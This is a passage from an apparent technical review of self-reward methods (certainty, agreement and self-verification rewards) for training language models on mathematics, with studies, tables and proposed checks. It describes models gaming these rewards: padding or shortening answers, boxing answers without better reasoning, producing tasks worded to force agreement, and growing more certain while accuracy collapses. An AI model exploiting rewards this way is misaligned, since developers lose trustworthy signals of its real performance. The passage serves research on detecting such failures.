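For any $\beta$ up to 1, both terms are largest when the model puts all its probability on the output that was most probable before training, so a weak penalty does not stop the model from sharpening to complete certainty.

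The other complication is that many of a model's solutions can end in the same answer. Suppose twelve solutions with probability 0.05 each lead to Canberra and two with probability 0.2 each lead to Sydney. Canberra is the more common answer, at 60%. Squaring the solutions' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 preserves their ranking but raises Sydney to 73%. A certainty reward can therefore reverse the model's majority answer, which may correct an error or introduce one, because it favours answers reached through a few high-probability solutions over those reached through many low-probability ones.

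An agreement reward avoids that reversal because it counts final answers. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the optimum for a fixed reward raises it to

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates drive the majority answer's probability to 1, provided that the majority answer stays the same and each update makes real progress. They checked this on four competition problems, drawing 1,024 answers at each step. Over 50 steps, the majority answers' probabilities rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%.

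### Early gains and later collapse

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematical problems with three certainty rewards, based on self-certainty, entropy and average log-probability. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell. With self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems rose from 52.4% to 58.3%, then fell to 45.4% by step 80. With the other two rewards, its training broke down within 40 steps.

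The pattern had exceptions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, improved from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH-500 over 80 steps of self-certainty training. Qwen3-4B, trained with the entropy reward, rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on the same test but fell from 50% to 31% on a much smaller set of harder problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, got worse from the start on both MATH-500 and school word problems.

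Much of the early gain had little to do with mathematics. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH-500 by whether they were right and whether they put the final answer in a box, as required.

| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers; its counts add up to 261.) The model's score rose by 28 answers in the first 20 steps because it boxed answers it would otherwise have left unboxed. The number of right answers fell slightly. This improvement required no knowledge of which answers were right, since anyone can see whether an answer is boxed.

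Zhang and colleagues link the later decline to words such as "but", "wait" and "however". A model is usually uncertain when it writes these words, so a certainty reward discourages them. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer and then doubted it until it ran out of space. After 40 training steps, it finished the same problems properly. After 80, in a polynomial long division, it reached $5x + 7x - 12x - 8x - 5x$ and wrote $-5x$ instead of $-13x$ without checking. The reward trains models not to write "Wait", which had helped them correct planted errors when Tsui added it to their replies.

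He and colleagues ran a longer comparison, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems. At first, the agreement reward worked at least as well as an answer key. Then accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. They varied four training settings across five intrinsic rewards and found that performance eventually got worse under nearly all the combinations. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

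The rewards failed in different ways. Self-certainty and agreement declined slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token has probability 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has probability 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has 0.00003. Rewards that average certainty over tokens produced longer answers, because a model can raise its average by repeating itself. If a 20-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 80 predictable tokens at −0.01 raises the average to −0.11. A model can increase both kinds of reward by changing the length of its answer, without becoming more certain about the problem.

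The two studies disagree about which models benefit. Zhang et al. blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, and found that blends with higher initial entropy gained more. He et al. found that base models had higher entropy than fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner. Both could be right, since a base model has more to learn about format but its majority answers are less reliable. The studies also used different rewards. A developer can't judge from entropy alone whether a model is safe to train this way.

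### Gains from wrong answers

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for certainty. On 22 problems, the model became surer of its most probable answer, but whether that answer was right or wrong did not change. The most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Yet training on a wrong answer could help with other problems. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-scoring solution was usually wrong and trained a model on each in turn. The answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. The researchers then chose 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, so the agreement reward almost always rewarded a wrong answer. Training on these problems still raised scores on two sets of competition problems.

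These gains can't have come from the model recognising its correct answers. Training may have taught it the expected format, or made it more confident in answers to other questions that it already tended to get right. Accuracy can rise even when the reward is wrong nearly every time, so a rise doesn't by itself show that a model drew on hidden knowledge of its own correctness.

Small training sets also prevented collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, the model kept its accuracy for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour much. They recommend intrinsic rewards mainly for adapting a model to a small set of questions it is about to answer.

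### Making the certainty reward more selective

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained three small models on the same kind of problems and saw a more severe failure. Between steps 30 and 80 of Intuitor training, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy fell much less in other runs in the paper, so the severity of the collapse is hard to predict.

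A model can become more certain and check its work more without giving a better answer. In one example, the model had to find the divisors of 284. Late in training, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, then listed and "confirmed" the divisors several times, leaving out 142 each time. Its average self-certainty was 101.6 for this wrong answer and 93.7 for the right answer it had given earlier in training.

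SIF, Lu and colleagues' alternative to relying on one average, sorts an answer's tokens from most to least certain and takes ten groups of 100 tokens along that ranking. One answer beats another if its tokens are more certain in at least eight of the ten groups. An answer gets a reward if it beats at least three-quarters of the other answers to the question. SIF ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips questions on which every remaining answer gets the same reward.

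The table gives average accuracy on twelve mathematics and science tests. The SIF scores come from the end of training, while the other methods' scores come from the best point in each run, which the researchers picked using an answer key.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | TTRL | SIF | Answer key as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
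| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF clearly works better than Intuitor here, and it kept most of its gains, while simpler changes did not. Rewarding only the two most certain answers to each question produced a peak validation score of 75.9% but a final score of 6.1%. A minimum length alone did not reproduce SIF's results either.

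The last column is a reason for caution about what the models learned. With both Qwen models, a reward computed without an answer key did better than one computed with it, and TTRL came within a point of the answer-key reward on all three models. In runs of this length, most of the improvement evidently doesn't depend on knowing which answers are right. The answers SIF selected were only 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the full batch. Training lasted just 115 steps, so we can't tell whether SIF prevents a collapse or only postpones it.

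### Why a good predictor makes a bad target

A reward can predict correctness well at the start of training and still lead a model to get everything wrong. Lu and colleagues prove this with a small invented model that answers one question. The model can give three kinds of answer, and only one of them, C, is right.

| Answer | Starting probability | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|
| B (wrong) | 0.80 | 0 |
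| C (right) | 0.19 | 1 |
| W (wrong) | 0.01 | 2 |

Before training, the score predicts correctness very well. A random right answer outranks a random wrong one unless the wrong one is W, which gives an AUC of $0.80/0.81$, or about 0.99. A researcher who tested the reward at this stage would conclude that it works very well.

Training multiplies each probability by $e^{d\theta}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here $d$ is the certainty score and $\theta$ grows with every update. At first, probability moves from B to C, and the chance of a right answer rises from 19% to about 52%. But W's probability grows faster than C's throughout and eventually overtakes it. The chance of a right answer falls towards zero while average certainty keeps rising.

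The AUC follows the damage exactly. It equals the share of wrong answers that are B, or

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.01\,e^{2\theta}},$$

and it reaches 0.5 at the same moment that accuracy peaks. From then on, the reward ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not. The scores haven't changed at all. Training has changed which answers the model writes, and it has moved them towards the rare cases where certainty was misleading.

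In real models, the judge changes too. The same weights write the answers and produce the certainty or the verdict, so an update that changes how the model writes may also change how it judges. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge would stop this second kind of drift, but not the first, which occurs in the example even though the scores are fixed.

A model can also earn a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had models invent tasks that they could or couldn't do, then judge each task eight times. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. The models began to produce tasks that were too simple or too complicated, using words that reliably led to agreement. Kale and Dhami had to filter out repeated tasks, odd wording and terms that made the judgement obvious, such as "image" and "video".

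With the filters, Llama 3.1 8B's score for consistent judgements about its own abilities rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, a relative gain of 28%. That score is close to what the training rewarded. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. This second gain is better evidence of a useful skill, but the labels in that set are the same for every model, so a model can learn to assign them without learning anything specific to itself.

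### Errors that the writer and the judge share

Random mistakes by a judge do limited harm in training. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent. Over many samples, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3, so training still favours the right ones.

Errors that a model makes both when answering and when judging don't average out. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will approve "Sydney" and may reject "Canberra" when it samples that answer. The wrong answer then earns a reward of 1 and the right one earns 0 at every step, and drawing more samples only makes training favor the wrong answer more consistently. Jin and colleagues' medical image tests suggest that this is a real concern.

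Shared errors can also make a self-judge less useful as training proceeds, even if it starts out accurate. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. The self-judge accepts all the right answers and rejects 35 of the wrong ones, but it accepts the other 15 because they rest on errors it shares. Its false positive rate is 30%. If training eliminates the 35 rejected answers and keeps the others in the same proportions, accuracy rises from 50% to 77%. The judge accepts every remaining wrong answer, so its false positive rate is now 100% and its reward no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. An outside judge that could recognise ten of those 15 errors would allow training to continue.

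An outside judge used as a training reward needs to make different mistakes from the model being trained, but it doesn't need to be better on average. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off across a wide range of methods. The less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it is to correlated errors and to models that exploit it.

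Private information could offset this disadvantage if it flagged errors that the model would otherwise rate as correct. But firmly learned falsehoods leave no internal sign of uncertainty, and those errors persist longest under self-reward.

### When self-reward can work

The best argument for self-reward is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination takes searching, but checking one takes only arithmetic. They trained two small base models on 4,000 puzzles, rewarding each solution that the model itself judged correct.

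Both models became more accurate than they did with a certainty reward. Around step 200, the share of correct verdicts fell as the models found wrong solutions that passed their own checks. The share then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the number of truly correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model began above 60% accuracy and ended above 80%. It succeeded with either of two checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one.

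This is encouraging, but verdicts that are right little more than half the time would be an unreliable basis for long training. He et al. classify the method as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic don't depend on the model, although the checker does. A calculator would have given the right verdict every time, and any other model that can add and multiply could have judged the same solutions. The experiment therefore supports self-checking on tasks where answers are easy to check, but it gives no evidence of privileged access.

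A developer can make the judge more reliable by checking it against something outside the model. A compiler can run a program against tests, a proof assistant can check each step of a formal proof, and a computer can test a proposed integral at a few points. These checks don't become more lenient as the model improves. If such a check covers every answer, the self-judge is unnecessary. A self-judge is more useful where outside checks are slow or cover only some of the answers. Those checks can train and correct the judge, which then scores the rest. Chen and colleagues used an answer key in this way to teach models to judge solutions, and Wu and Raghunathan used reference solutions. According to He and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of self-verification as rewards for mathematical reasoning, by a different method from theirs.

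A model's earlier judgements can also anchor the reward, though more weakly. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to choose the better of two answers without human labels. The model gave eight verdicts on each pair. The researchers combined the average of these verdicts with the average of the labels the model had produced for the same pair earlier in training, and rewarded verdicts that matched the result. They gave no reward if the two averages cancelled out. They also gave a small bonus to explanations that resembled the model's other explanations.

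| Model | Before training | Human labels | Current majority only | ConsistRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6% | 69.8% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 73.5% |

These are average accuracies on five sets of comparisons that the models didn't train on. The results show that a judge can improve by training on its own consistency, and remembering old verdicts seems to protect it from sudden swings. But the memory will also contain any mistakes the model made from the beginning. Liang and colleagues trained for only four passes through the data, and they didn't use the resulting judges to train a model that could learn to exploit them.

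### Tests to run before trusting a self-reward

A developer should first measure whether the reward ranks right answers above wrong ones within each question, because GRPO compares only answers to the same question. A score calculated across questions can be misleading. Models are usually more certain on easy questions, so certainty may have a high AUC over a whole exam even if it is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones on any single question. An agreement reward ranks answers perfectly when the majority is right and is useless or worse when the majority is wrong, so the developer also needs to know how often the majority is right.

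Another useful check is to train a second copy of the model on a reward unrelated to correctness, such as one point for putting the answer in a box. If that copy improves as much, the self-judgement has added nothing. Counting right answers regardless of format, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a version of the same test that takes less compute. Tracking length and repetition will catch cruder failures. In Lu and colleagues' Intuitor runs, for instance, the most frequent word made up an average of 9.1% of an answer at the best point and 11.5% at the end.

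A short trial run can show how soon a model is likely to fail. He and colleagues trained seven models with an agreement reward and recorded when the reward's accuracy dropped below 1%. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, this took between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. A developer needs at least a small set of problems with known answers to calculate the reward's accuracy, although He and colleagues say that the test requires no correct answers.

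The most important test compares the self-judge with an outside judge on the model's answers that are known to be wrong. The outside judge should be about as capable as the model, come from a different family and see the same text. The developer first adjusts the judges' thresholds so that both accept the same share of right answers, because otherwise a judge could look better just by rejecting more of everything. The developer then measures what share of the wrong answers each judge accepts. A self-judge that accepts more of its own errors than the outside judge does is a poor source of rewards, even if it scores well overall.

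The developer should repeat the comparison every few dozen training steps, because the reward in Lu and colleagues' example would easily have passed a single comparison before training. Each repeat should use new answers from the current model and a fixed set of old ones. If the self-judge gets worse on the old answers, the judge has changed, and going back to an earlier copy may help. If it gets worse only on the new answers, the model has started making more errors that the judge misses, and an earlier copy would probably miss them too. The outside judge's results on the same new answers then show whether the errors have become harder to detect for both judges or only for the model that wrote them.

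To test privileged access directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on its own verdicts, another on the verdicts of an equally capable outside judge, and a third on an answer key, then compare the three. None of the experiments above includes that comparison. Until someone makes it, a developer with both judges can send the answers on which they disagree to a person or a slower outside check, and withhold the reward until the result comes back.
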